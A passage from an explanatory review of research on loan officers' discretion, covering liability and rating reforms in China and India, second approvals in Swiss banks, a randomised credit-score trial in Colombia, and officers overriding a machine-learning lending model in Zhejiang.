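|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 4 | 53% | 80% |
| 5 | 49% | 86% |
| 6 | 47% | 92% |
| 7 | 56% | 95% |
| 8 | 62% | 100% |

Before the reform, a firm rated 7 was no more likely to repay on time than one rated 3. Afterwards, the chance of on-time repayment rose with each step up in rating. A stronger economy doesn't explain why the ratings became better predictors of repayment, though it could explain why more firms repaid.

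Qian and colleagues then adjusted for each firm's size, debts, profits and past defaults. After the reform, one extra point on the rating was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of full repayment, compared with no difference before it. The new ratings therefore contained information about repayment that those recorded facts didn't. They also reflected past defaults better. Firms that had defaulted in the previous year got worse ratings than similar firms that hadn't, whereas before the reform they had got slightly better ones.

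The bank used the better information to set interest rates. Before the reform, a firm's rating had no clear effect on its interest rate. Afterward, a firm rated four points higher paid about 0.3 percentage points less, on an average rate of 6.9%. Interest rates also became better predictors of default, which suggests that the bank knew more about its borrowers. If officers had always known which firms were risky and had only started writing it down, the old interest rates should have predicted default too.

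One case from 2005 closely resembles a low-side override. A copper company had lost money for years and paid several loans late, so a rating based on public information would probably have led to a refusal. The officers learned that another company was negotiating to help restructure the business, questioned the managers about the plan and raised their initial rating. The company repaid on time. In another case, local officials lobbied the bank on behalf of a struggling textile company. The officers rated the company favourably, perhaps because of that pressure, and it defaulted. A reviewer who knew only that both firms were weak and had good ratings could not have told the cases apart.

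### What else changed in the Chinese reform

The reform divided lending into five stages (investigation, verification, discussion, approval and monitoring) and made individuals responsible at each one. Qian and colleagues describe this as giving officers more authority, but the officer's new responsibility was for the rating. A committee chaired by the branch president still voted on every loan as a second approval.

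China had also just joined the World Trade Organization, and its banks expected foreign competition. The economy was growing quickly, and the highest interest rate in the data rose from 7.8% to 11.6%, so the bank could charge risky firms more. All the bank's branches came under the new rules at about the same time, so the study has no unreformed branches for comparison. The results hold after allowing for the number of competing banks nearby and the firm's past loans from the bank, and they hold separately for state-owned and other firms.

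Without a true comparison group, the closest substitute is to compare regions. Staff on the coast were better trained than staff inland and made fewer mistakes with the new rules, so the reform should have had more effect there. Ratings did come to influence interest rates more on the coast than inland. But the improvement in predicting defaults was only slightly larger on the coast, and that difference could be due to chance.

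Qian and colleagues also had no records of dismissals or demotions, so their data don't show how often the bank held an officer liable. They did find that, among 299 officers, those whose on-time repayment rate was 20 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted. The officers may have rated firms more carefully to get promoted, to avoid blame, or both.

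There are some signs that officers became more cautious. The share of loans with the top rating fell from 11% to 1.5%, though the firms' finances had improved on average. Officers who gave lower ratings were also more likely to be promoted, by about 12 percentage points for each point lower on the rating scale. Qian and colleagues suggest that these officers were handling harder cases, but an ambitious officer might conclude that giving lower ratings improves the chance of promotion.

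Among 2,416 loans made after the reform, ratings predicted repayment better when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer. The estimated effect of one rating point on the chance of repayment rises from about 3 percentage points at the average of 1.7 years together to about 4 with another 1.4 years. Rotating officers between branches would break up these pairs, which complicates the case for rotation. But the bank didn't assign officers to presidents at random, and perhaps only good officers lasted long enough to work with the same president for years.

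### Vigilance investigations in India

Employees of India's public banks are legally public servants, so anti-corruption rules apply to them. The Central Vigilance Commission, a federal body, investigates suspected fraud. In *Banking Reform in India*, Banerjee, Cole and Duflo (2004) report that bankers believed a single bad loan could start an investigation and that they would then have to prove their innocence. Cases could take years, and even an officer whom the Commission cleared might have lost her post or missed a promotion in the meantime.

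The Commission thought these fears were exaggerated. In 1999 it recommended a major penalty in 28% of the cases that reached it, a minor penalty in 32%, and a warning or no penalty in 40%. But an officer had very little to gain from taking the risk, because her salary was more or less fixed and her bank neither rewarded good loans nor penalised needless refusals.

One of the better public banks had rules that used a firm's sales and working capital to calculate the most it could borrow. In the files of 253 firms, officers granted less than this limit in 78% of cases, and exactly the same amount as the year before in 64%. Most of the firms that got the same amount had growing sales, and inflation was at least 5%, so their credit was shrinking in real terms.

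Officers' caution in keeping firms' limits unchanged doesn't seem to have come from soft information. If it had, last year's limit should have counted for more with long-standing clients, whom the bank knows better. Banerjee and colleagues found that it counted for at least as much with clients of less than five years. Officers also ignored whether a firm was making a loss, though losses predicted default and the figures they relied on didn't. Fear of liability may explain their caution, but so may the lack of any reward for the extra work of reassessing limits.

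### Lending after a fraud

Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of fear in two ways. The 2004 study used monthly lending data from 27 public banks and the dates on which the Commission charged or punished 87 officials for major frauds. After a charge or punishment, lending across the official's whole bank fell by about 3% to 5% relative to the other banks. The gap lasted for up to 18 months and was no longer detectable after two years. Lending had started to fall up to a year before the Commission acted. Staff may already have known about the investigation, but worsening loans could also have led the bank to cut its lending and attracted investigators.

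The later study, *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009), looked at individual branches, combining data on about 900 credit frauds with quarterly lending figures from some 43,000 branches. It started from the discovery of a fraud or suspected fraud, which didn't always lead to charges against an officer. After one discovery, the chance of another at the same branch the next year rose from 0.08% to about 2.4%, partly because investigators were uncovering the same people's older frauds.

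In the next quarter, the branch's lending grew 3.7 percentage points less than lending elsewhere. Branch lending normally grew by 3.5% a quarter, so this branch's lending stopped growing. For the next two years it grew about 2 points a quarter more slowly than lending at other branches, and the total shortfall reached nearly 20%. In a longer version of the test, the slowdown lasted 11 quarters.

The standard errors behind these figures assume that a branch's results in different quarters are independent, which they probably aren't. Banerjee and colleagues present a corrected version, but its estimates match those of a simpler regression that leaves out national trends in credit. In the corrected version, the shortfall is about 17%, and the slowdown in three of the eight later quarters could be due to chance.

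Other branches of the same bank in the same town slowed down much less. Their lending growth fell by about 0.7 percentage points in the quarter after the discovery, roughly a fifth of the normal quarterly rate, and then recovered. Their officers had no part in the fraud, so their slowdown is better evidence of fear than the larger one at the affected branch, where the bank may have removed a corrupt officer or stopped lending to her contacts. Other banks in the town didn't lend more to make up for the slowdown.

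D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2019), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, found that Chinese state-owned firms similarly cut back on guaranteeing loans after they saw other firms punished for improper guarantees.

Private bank staff weren't public servants, so the vigilance rules that Banerjee and colleagues describe shouldn't have applied to them. Yet private branches also lent less after a fraud, and the estimated drop was larger than at public banks, though less precise. Banks of any kind probably tighten control of a branch where they find fraud, so at least part of the 20% may have nothing to do with fear of a government investigation.

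### What happened to the quality of the loans

There is only weak evidence that investigations made officers choose borrowers more carefully. In the year after a fraud was discovered, the branch moved its lending towards industries with fewer late payers, but this shift had reversed a year later and could be due to chance when industry risk was measured another way. In the two years after the discovery, the branch's share of bad loans was 9 to 10 percentage points higher than its usual level would predict. Slower lending would raise that share by itself, because there were fewer new loans to dilute the old ones, and investigators were also finding bad loans that officers had hidden.

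Banerjee and colleagues suspect that some officers responded to an investigation by evergreening. Penalties hardly rose with the size of the loss. Of about 75 senior officials found guilty of corruption, 46 had their pay cut and 21 lost their jobs. Scrutiny declined within a few years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation causes an officer a loss of 480 in pay, career prospects and worry, whatever the size of the loan. A firm can't repay, and three defaults in ten currently lead to an investigation, so her average loss from admitting the default is 144. If she lends the firm more to cover the payment, it has an even chance of recovering, and if it fails next year, only one default in ten will lead to an investigation. Her average loss from hiding the problem is therefore 24. The new loan may be much larger than the old one, but the bank bears the extra loss.

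The timing of defaults fits this explanation. Bad credit grew faster than usual in the year of the discovery, slower the next year and faster again the year after. But the slowdown could easily be due to chance, and the later acceleration is only borderline statistically significant.

### Why the two results differ

Under the formula from the first section, a bigger penalty can make a reasonable officer refuse too often. If a repaid loan is worth 6 to her and a refusal is worth nothing, then G = 6 and R = 0. If one default in ten leads to an investigation with a penalty of 480, her average penalty per default is 48, so B = −48. Her cut-off is then 6/54, or 11%, close to the bank's cut-off of just under 12%.

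Now a colleague comes under investigation, and the loan officer thinks the chance has risen to three in ten. Only the penalty changes, to B = −144, so her cut-off falls to 6/150, or 4%. She therefore refuses an applicant with an 8% chance of default, although the loan would earn the bank about 2.6 on average.

The larger penalty can also discourage her from investigating the applicant. Suppose a visit could at best lower her estimate of the risk from 8% to 5%. When her cut-off was 11%, she might have gone, because bad news could have led her to refuse the loan. With a cut-off of 4%, she will refuse it whatever she finds, so she has no reason to go.

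Signing a rating is different because the officer can protect herself by being accurate. If the bank blames her for a default only when she rated the firm too highly, she can give a doubtful firm a 4 and explain why, and the committee can still lend to it at a higher interest rate. In India, an officer's only sure protection was to avoid making the loan or to repeat last year's decision.

The Chinese officers could also earn promotion through good results, whereas promotion in India's public banks depended mainly on seniority. The Indian officers who faced a penalty in Cole and colleagues' experiment didn't turn away many more good borrowers, but their contract also paid them a bonus for every good loan.

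This explanation is plausible, but the two studies can't test it because they cover different countries and measure different things. Qian and colleagues had data only on loans the bank made, so they couldn't see whether Chinese officers also refused more good applicants. Banerjee and colleagues had no officers' ratings, so they couldn't see whether Indian officers judged firms more accurately while lending to fewer of them.

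### Whether US bankers lose their jobs

A loan officer can be punished for a bad loan without a government investigation, since her employer can dismiss her. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) examines the careers of US corporate bankers, who arrange large loans to companies and negotiate terms rather than override a score. An earlier draft (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) covers nearly 1,500 of them between 1994 and 2014.

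Bankers were more likely to leave their bank after one of their borrowers defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating downgraded. The effect was stronger when the banker had set loose terms or when the losses were severe. Bankers who stayed in the business set stricter terms on later loans. The link with loose terms suggests that banks gave some weight to how the banker had made the decision, but loose terms may also lead to larger losses, which could explain the link.

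A banker who left may have resigned or moved to a competitor rather than been fired. Discussion slides that the FDIC, a US bank regulator, published on the study also point out that defaults cluster in recessions, here in 2000–02 and 2008–10, when banks may be cutting staff anyway. A banker whose borrower defaulted in 2009 might have left even if all her loans had been sound. The slides also note that bankers who made more loans were more likely to be promoted, so the threat of losing a job worked against the reward for lending more.

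### Protecting officers who were careful

In January 1999 India's Vigilance Commission tried to reassure officers by adding a chapter on banks to its manual, which said that a loss need not always lead to an inquiry. But the chapter also said that once there was a "vigilance angle", an investigation had to find out who was accountable. Banerjee and colleagues found that the drop in a branch's lending after a fraud was only about 6% smaller after the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

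One likely reason is that the chapter didn't protect officers from the investigation itself. Suppose 400 of the 480 in the example comes from years under suspicion and 80 from the final punishment. A rule that clears every careful officer would reduce her expected penalty from 144 to 120. Her cut-off would rise from 4% to just under 5%, so she would still refuse the applicant with an 8% risk. To change her decision, the rule would have to establish before a formal case begins that she was careful, or make the case much shorter.

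In April 2004 the government went further and removed junior loan officers from the Commission's jurisdiction. Banerjee and colleagues' study covers an earlier period, so it can't show whether those officers began to lend more.

India now also has a staff accountability framework for failed loans, and China exempts officers who followed due diligence procedures. Both rules require judging whether the officer did her job properly, which a default alone can't show. None of the studies described here measured either rule's effect on lending.

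In principle, such an exemption could make officers too lenient. If an officer with a complete file faces no penalty, then B = 0, and with G = 6 and R = 0 the formula gives a cut-off of 100%, so she would approve anyone whose paperwork was in order. The 5% quality test in the US pilot had a similar weakness.

An exemption based on paperwork also gives less protection to overrides that rest on soft information. An officer would be safest following the score and completing the checklist, even when she knew the score was wrong. The Chinese bank's signed ratings partly avoid this problem, because the bank can compare an officer's ratings with how all her loans turned out. A hundred rated loans are much better evidence of her judgement than one default.

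A bank could measure the effect of an exemption by introducing it first at a randomly chosen half of its branches. If fear of liability had been holding officers back, those branches should approve more applicants just below the score's pass mark, and those loans should default no more often than the bank's own cut-off allows. If approvals rise and defaults go well past that level, the exemption has made officers careless. The bank should also track how each officer's ratings compare with repayment, since approvals could rise because officers are less afraid or because they are less careful.

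## Second approvals in Switzerland and credit scores in Colombia

Liability and rotation check an officer's judgement after the bank has lent the money. A lender can also check it beforehand. Several Swiss banks made a second person approve what the officer proposed, and a Colombian bank ran a randomised trial of putting a credit score next to the officer's opinion.

The Swiss officers could override ratings computed by a scoring formula, so their records are more direct evidence on overrides than anything in the earlier sections. The Colombian score predicted default but didn't recommend a decision. The Colombian trial measured how seeing the score changed people's work, not how often they overruled it.

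### How the Swiss banks rated a small firm

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied six regional banks that used the same rating software. Their data cover 10,568 ratings of 3,661 small businesses by 580 loan officers between 2006 and 2013.

The software turned a firm's accounts, age and repayment history into a score between 0 and 1. The loan officer then answered seven questions about the firm's management and prospects, mostly by marking it below average, average or above average. The software combined the score and the answers into a rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). The officer's answers had no effect on the rating if the firm's score was below 0.75, and counted for more as the score rose from 0.75 to 0.875.

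The officer could then override the rating in either direction, by any number of notches. She had to file a report explaining why, but the banks accepted explanations as vague as "bank-specific reasons".

In 77% of cases the rating then went to a credit officer, who could accept or change it and made the final decision. Whether a rating needed this second approval depended on the loan officer's rank and on how much the bank had lent the firm, so the loan officer knew in advance. Loan officers' pay or appraisals depended on how much they lent, while credit officers' appraisals depended partly on whether loans were repaid. The rating affected the terms a bank could offer, so the loan officer usually wanted a higher one than the credit officer did.

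### Which ratings the officers changed

Loan officers overrode 18% of the computed ratings. The average override was only 0.06 notches upwards, but officers raised the ratings of firms that scored below 0.75 by an average of 0.39 notches and lowered those of firms that scored above 0.875 by an average of 0.15.

An officer could use what she knew about the weak firms only by overriding the rating, because the software ignored her answers. For the strong firms, her answers had raised the rating by an average of 0.40 notches before any override. The limits of the scale also explain part of the pattern, since a firm rated 1 can't go down and a firm rated 8 can't go up.

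Officers also used their discretion to keep ratings steady from one review to the next. *Aspects of Stability in the Financial Sector* (Schaller, 2013) includes a co-authored study of 3,756 firms at nine Swiss banks with the same software. Changes in financial scores alone would have lowered the ratings of 24% of firms and raised those of 25% between their first and second reviews. Officers reversed about 18% of this movement by changing their answers or overriding the result, and did so almost as much for improvements as for declines.

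An officer might have good reason to do this if she knows that a firm's trouble has passed, as with the printing shop's broken machine. Schaller tested this explanation on 1,027 firms with a third review. For 46% of them, the score change had partly or fully reversed by that review. If officers had known which changes were temporary, they would have resisted those more than the lasting ones, but they resisted both about equally, by 22% and 20%.

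Officers seem to have responded more to a change in a firm's rating class, and its consequences, than to the firm's finances. Among firms whose scores had changed by similar small amounts, they offset 16% to 31% of a change in class. They also offset more as the banks got used to the software, from 13% to 15% of the movement at banks that had used it for less than 21 months to 28% to 31% at banks that had used it for longer.

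The explanation for why officers smoothed ratings changed between versions of the study. *Information or Insurance?* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2012) concluded that officers were protecting clients from swings in interest rates, because they smoothed ratings more when ratings had a stronger effect on interest rates. Schaller's later version confirms that smoothing was more common at banks that tied interest rates closely to ratings. But within a bank, officers didn't resist the rating changes that affected interest rates most any more than they resisted others. Schaller suggests that they disliked telling clients about a new price. Comparisons between banks are weak evidence either way, because only one of the nine banks had no link between ratings and interest rates.

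Avoiding an awkward phone call isn't a financial motive, and it affects how loan officers handle good news as well as bad. A lender that looks only for overrides that favour the borrower would miss those that go against the borrower.

### When someone else had to approve

One might expect officers to put in less effort when a superior has the last word, or to become more careful. Brown and colleagues found neither. Officers who needed approval gave about as many non-committal "average" answers as officers who didn't, and across all six banks they overrode about as often. (At the three banks that applied one rule to nearly all ratings, officers who needed approval overrode about 6 percentage points more often.)

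But after controlling for the firm's score, size and industry and the officer's experience, officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher when a proposal needed approval, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a notch.

The credit officers partly reversed these increases, lowering ratings by 0.12 notches on average. They reversed about one upward override in six, but a rating that the loan officer had raised through her answers to the questions was hardly more likely to be corrected than any other. An override came with a report and a visible gap between the computed and proposed ratings, while a mark of "above average" for management looked like an ordinary part of the process.

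Loan officers seem to have learned this. Brown and colleagues split the ratings by how many the officer had already completed, with the line at 22:

| Effect of needing approval, in notches | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rating | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| Part that came through the officer's answers | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Part that came through overrides | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Experienced officers inflated ratings as much as new ones did, but most of their inflation had moved to a part of the rating that nobody corrected. A bank that tracked only overrides would have thought inflation had fallen by half.

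The software made this easy because, according to Schaller, officers could try different answers and see the resulting rating before they saved anything. The officers in Berg, Puri and Rocholl's study gamed their software in a similar way.

An approver who expects inflated ratings also creates a problem for honest loan officers. Suppose, with invented figures, that loan officers raise 30 ratings, of which 20 deserve it. The credit officer knows that some are inflated but can't tell which, so she reverses five at random. On average, about three of those five were right. A loan officer who never inflates is treated the same as one who always does, so her best defence is to start inflating. The Swiss credit officers behaved somewhat like this, correcting loan officers who habitually proposed high ratings no more severely than the rest.

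After a correction, a loan officer's next proposal was as generous as usual. An earlier version of the research, in Schaller's thesis, reported that loan officers whom credit officers had often corrected went on to propose higher ratings. The later test is more reliable because it compares each officer with herself. In a comparison between officers, one who always inflates ratings will have both more corrections and higher proposals.

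### How much of the inflation the approval rule caused

The estimate of 0.2 notches comes from comparing banks as well as officers. Three of the six banks required approval for at least 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so any other difference between those banks could produce the gap. Brown and colleagues allowed for differences between individual firms and officers, but six banks provide little evidence for separating the effect of approval from other differences between banks.

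Only one bank, called Bank B in the paper, had plenty of ratings of both kinds. The effect there was 0.16 notches before allowing for officers' experience and gender. After allowing for them, it was 0.09, which could be due to chance. Banks also differed a lot. About three quarters of Bank B's ratings needed approval, yet its officers raised ratings by an average of 0.03 notches, compared with 0.28 for all ratings that needed approval.

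So the rule probably caused some inflation, but less than the headline estimate. The shift from overrides to answers is harder to explain by differences between banks, although more and less experienced officers may also have worked at different banks.

### Whether the changes predicted default

At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could match 3,889 ratings to later defaults, of which there were 161. They asked whether firms that officers had rated more highly than the neutral formula would have done were less likely to default. (They describe the period as 12 months in the text and 24 months in their tables.)

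The most useful results are for firms that scored below 0.75. The software ignored officers' answers for these firms, so every departure from the formula was an override:

| Firms scoring below 0.75 | No second approval | Second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 319 | 1,094 |
| Default rate | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Change in default rate for each notch the officer added | −4.0 points | −5.5 points |
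| Change for each notch the credit officer added | n/a | 0.0 points |

Officers' overrides were therefore informative. When an officer raised a weak firm's rating by one notch, its default risk was lower by roughly one third to two thirds of the average. The smaller estimate rests on about 40 defaults and is only borderline significant, but the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The credit officers' corrections did not help predict default. The firms they marked down defaulted no more often than other firms with the same proposed rating. If the officers had been picking out undeserved upgrades, those firms should have defaulted more often. The estimate is precise enough to rule out that a one-notch change by a credit officer predicted default as well as one by a loan officer.

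This is possible despite the inflation because, as in the Indian experiment, ratings can be too high and still rank borrowers in roughly the right order. Brown and colleagues instead suggest that officers mainly inflated the ratings of firms that deserved higher ones, which would have the same result.

The 2012 version of the smoothing study found that officers' changes only weakly predicted how loans turned out. But it examined how officers responded when a firm's score moved, which is a different question. An officer may know that a client is sounder than its accounts suggest without knowing whether this year's dip in its score will last.

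Lending terms could distort all of these results. A firm that a credit officer marked down may have had to offer more collateral or accept a smaller loan, making it less likely to default and hiding a good correction. A firm with a raised rating may have paid a lower interest rate, which would make the upgrade look wiser than it was. The tests also control for the firm's score only in broad bands, so some of the officers' apparent knowledge may be information already included in the formula.

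Even with these doubts, there is no sign that the second approval improved the ratings, and it added to costs. Schaller's abstract describes it as clearly inferior on cost because it made the process no more accurate.

### A score for credit committees in Colombia

BancaMia, a Colombian bank, lends to very small businesses that have no audited accounts. A loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then meet as a committee, which can approve the loan, change its size or length, or refuse it. If the committee can't decide, it can refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information.

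Both of these take up the bank's time. A regional manager earns at least four times an officer's basic wage and supervises between 15 and 80 offices. But the committee members' bonuses depended on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, regardless of who had made the decision, so they lost little by passing a difficult case on.

In 2010 the bank hired consultants to build a credit score that predicted each borrower's chance of default. The score used only information already in the committee's files, including the officers' impressions of how well organised the business was, and weighted it using the bank's past loans.

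In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested credit scores for four months in eight branches in Colombia, without changing anyone's pay. A research assistant sat in on each committee and randomly assigned each application to one of three arms as the discussion of it began. In the first, the committee worked as usual with no score. In the second, it saw the score before it started. In the third, it had to reach an interim decision without the score, knowing that it would see the score straight afterwards and could then change its mind.

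| | No score | Score at the start | Score after an interim decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time per application | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Refusals, as a share of decisions | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjusting for loan size, length and risk, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that the score cut the share of undecided applications by 4.6 percentage points, from 11%. Referrals to the regional manager fell by about half and requests for more information by about a quarter, though the second result is borderline.

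The committees also spent about 46 seconds, or 16%, longer on each application. The increase was concentrated in larger loans and in applications that took a long time anyway, which suggests extra effort rather than distraction. A bonus with a penalty made the Indian officers in Cole and colleagues' experiment open 6% to 9% more of each file. Time spent and pages opened are different measures, but the score's effect was not obviously smaller than that of pay.

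Whether the extra effort was worth it depends on what it replaced. It comes to about 17 minutes of committee time for each additional application decided, or roughly an hour of staff time if three or four people attend. A second trip to the borrower and a second meeting would probably take more staff time.

Refusals were rare. The percentages imply one refusal in the group without a score and about 15 in the other two. The number of loans the bank eventually issued didn't change, so the regional manager or a second committee would probably have refused those applicants anyway.

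### The score that hadn't arrived yet

The third arm distinguishes between a score informing the committee and a score changing how the committee uses what it already knows. A committee that needed the score's information would postpone its decision until it saw the score, or would change its interim decision afterwards.

Before they saw the score, committees in the third arm were already 3.9 percentage points more likely than the no-score group to have reached a decision. After they saw it, the gap was 5.2 points. About three quarters of the effect therefore came from expecting the score, though this share is rough because each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Committees almost never revised an interim decision, and they never revised a refusal.

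Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score improved the committee members' incentives. They can't say exactly how, and they mention several possibilities that would affect overrides differently.

One explanation is that the score works as a check on loan officers and branch managers. An officer who has talked up a friend's business knows that the score will soon appear next to her opinion, and so does a manager who hasn't read the file. Both have a reason to be honest and careful. This would improve overrides, because an officer would disagree with the score only when she could defend her decision.

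Another is that the score protects committee members from blame. In an invented example using the first section's terms, a member gains 30 from a repaid loan and loses 120 from a default on a loan her committee approved. If the committee refers the loan to the regional manager, she gains 28 and loses only 60, because the manager shares the blame. For an applicant with a 10% risk of default, deciding is worth 15 to her and referring is worth about 19, so she refers. If she can point to a good score when the loan fails, and so loses only 70, deciding is worth 20 and she decides, which saves the manager's time. But the score protects her only when she agrees with it, so it could make her less willing to override an inaccurate one.

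The trial can't separate these two explanations, since both would produce more decisions. The evidence against members simply following the score is that they decided before seeing it and that lending got no worse.

A third explanation doesn't involve the score. Committees may find it easier to commit to an interim decision because they can take it back. A fourth arm, with an interim decision and no score to follow, would have tested this. Committees stood by their interim decisions, which is evidence against this explanation, but not decisive evidence, because people often stick to an answer once they have given it.

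### Defaults and profit

The random comparison shows no clear effect on defaults, but it probably understates the effect of the score because committees learned from it. In the first month, committees were about 8 percentage points more likely to reach a decision when they had a score. By the third month the gap had closed, because committees had become more likely to decide on applications without a score. Paravisini and Schoar think the members had learned to work out the score for themselves.

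So they also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no score. The pilot branches lent as much as before, and their borrowers' average score did not change. The share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points, and the share of lent money that the bank collected rose by 1.5 points, or about $20 on a typical loan of $1,300. Returns also varied less from loan to loan, which suggests that the committees were matching loans to borrowers better.

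The results on defaults and returns are borderline significant, and 16 branches are too few for the usual tests to be reliable. But the researchers chose the branches and the dates, so the bank can't have picked branches that were about to improve. The trial is good evidence that a score makes committees work harder and make more decisions, and weaker evidence that it makes lending more profitable.

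### Why the score worked better than the superior

Both checks relied on information from the loan officer. The Swiss credit officer reviewed a file the loan officer had written, and the Colombian score was calculated from facts the loan officer had collected.

One difference is pay. The Swiss loan officers had reason to want higher ratings than the credit officer did, so every correction went against their interests. The Colombian committee members shared a bonus that fell when loans went bad, and a check meets less resistance from people who mostly want the right answer.

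The other difference is that the Colombian officers had the score for only four months. Over that period it predicted default about as well as before, so Paravisini and Schoar found no sign that officers had changed the information they collected. But the committees took only two months or so to learn how the facts in a file became a score, and some of those facts were the officer's own impressions. An officer who knows that a "well organised" business scores better can describe more businesses that way. The Swiss officers started moving their inflation into the answers after only a couple of dozen ratings. The Colombian score might have become a worse predictor in the same way after a year or two, especially under volume pay.

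A lender can have loan officers save their answers before they see the resulting rating, so that they can't adjust the answers to get the rating they want. It can also compare each officer's answers with repayment, as the Chinese bank could with its signed ratings, and do the same for the approvers. The Swiss banks could have made both comparisons with their own records.

### More room to disagree, with the same pay

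The supplier experiment by Costello and colleagues also left pay unchanged. Its lenders already had a score, and a slider gave them discretion, whereas the Colombian trial introduced a score for people who already had discretion. Risk improved only where the lenders were likely to have information that the model lacked.

Together with the Swiss results, this suggests that a tool helps more when the person using it has private knowledge and no strong reason to misuse it. The Swiss officers had both private knowledge and a reason to misuse the tool, so their overrides predicted default, but they also inflated their ratings. None of these studies varied pay and tools at the same time, so they can't show how much better the Swiss officers' overrides would have been under a different contract.

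The Colombian design also lets a lender judge overrides in a way that the other two don't. If the officer records her opinion before she sees the score, the lender can compare her initial opinion, the score's prediction and her final decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that out of 1,000 applications she would approve 90 that would be refused on their scores. After seeing the scores, she refuses 60 of the 90 and still approves 30. If 2 of those 30 default, the default rate on her overrides is about 7%, below the 12% break-even rate from the first section.

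The 60 applicants have no repayment record, so the lender would have to lend to a random 20 of them to find out whether she was right to defer to the score. If only one of the 20 defaulted, she had probably been turning down good loans because of the score.

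## Loan officers overruling an AI model in China

The Colombian committees saw a prediction of default and made their own decision. At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, a machine-learning model also recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long, and a loan officer then decides. Most of the loans that officers approved in 2024 were ones the model had recommended refusing, which gave Chen and colleagues many low-side overrides to study.

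Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the model's terms. On average, officers did slightly worse than the model in the December 2025 draft and slightly better in the April 2026 revision, which covers the same loans. The result reversed because the researchers changed one assumption about the applicants the model refused.

### Why the lender brought officers back

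The company's officers judged applications on their own until 2020, and a model made every decision without them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped the company's interest rates at 24%. The company could no longer charge some risky borrowers enough to cover its losses on them, so the model had to refuse applicants it could otherwise have accepted. Competition for small businesses was also growing, and the company wanted to reach customers for whom soft information mattered more. It hired experienced officers from other lenders and let them make the final decisions.

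An application now goes first to a customer officer, who helps the applicant fill in the forms and collects the business's accounts. The model combines these with more than 20,000 other variables, from credit records to data on personal spending, and produces a report. The report lists a loan amount, interest rate and term even when the model recommends refusal. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. She then makes the decision and records her reasons and what she learned in the meeting.

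Applicants are assigned to officers at random, which helps the study because officers can't choose easy applicants or friends. Approved borrowers get a line of credit and draw on it four times on average.

The company approved 28,198 loans in 2024. Chen and colleagues excluded loans that were not yet due when they collected the data, and some with missing records. That left 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers.

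### How the study scores a decision

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with one loan. The model proposed a credit limit of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) at 15.8% interest, and the officer changed this to 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan on 1 January 2024 and had repaid it by 17 December, with about 6,900 yuan in interest. To calculate the profit on the officer's loan, the researchers discounted each payment at the rate banks charge each other, added up the results and subtracted the 100,000 yuan lent, which gave 5,933 yuan.

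The calculation for the model's decision assumes that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much. That borrower would draw 50,000 yuan, repay on the same dates and pay 15.8% interest, earning the lender 3,491 yuan. The officer's loan therefore earned 2,442 yuan more, or 2.44% of the sum she lent.

The officer's lead depends on that halving. The borrower drew exactly 100,000 yuan, which the model's limit would also have allowed. If the borrower had drawn the same sum at the model's higher rate, the lender would have earned about 6,980 yuan, and the officer would have been about 1.05% behind. Chen and colleagues found that borrowers with higher limits draw more, almost in proportion. But that could be because lenders give higher limits to people who need more money, and this borrower might have wanted 100,000 yuan whatever the limit.

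The method also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would have defaulted on the model's loan too. Miao Liu of Boston College, who discussed the paper at a conference in May 2026, considers this the most troubling assumption. In an invented example, the model proposes 50,000, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower can't cope with the larger debt and repays only half, so the lender loses 100,000. The method assumes that the model's loan would also have lost half, or 25,000, and estimates the damage from the officer's decision at 75,000. If the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan with 5,000 in profit for the lender, the actual damage is 105,000.

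The same assumption makes cautious decisions look worse than they are. When an officer lends less than the model proposed and the borrower repays, the method assumes the borrower would also have repaid the larger loan. If the borrower could repay only because the loan was smaller, the method does not count this as a benefit of the officer's decision.

### Slightly worse or slightly better than the model

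Officers lent more than the model proposed, for longer and at lower interest rates:

| Average per loan | Model's terms | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit, December 2025 draft | 13,377 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Profit, April 2026 revision | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

In the December draft, the officers' loans earned less than they would have on the model's terms, by an average of 0.495% of the sum lent. The median difference was almost exactly zero, but a minority of decisions lost far more than the best ones gained. In the revision, the officers' loans earned more than they would have on the model's terms, by an average of 0.209% of the sum lent, and officers did better than the model on 57% of loans. Even after Chen and colleagues trimmed the extreme values,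 the worst result in the revision was a loss of 23.6% of the sum lent, and the best was a gain of 11.4%.

Officers and the model disagreed widely about how much to lend, so the average covers very different cases. For a quarter of the loans, the officer's limit was at least five times the model's, and for another quarter it was at least 10% lower. Loan size, interest rate, term and the model's refusals together help explain the officers' results, and loan size accounts for about nine tenths of what they explain.

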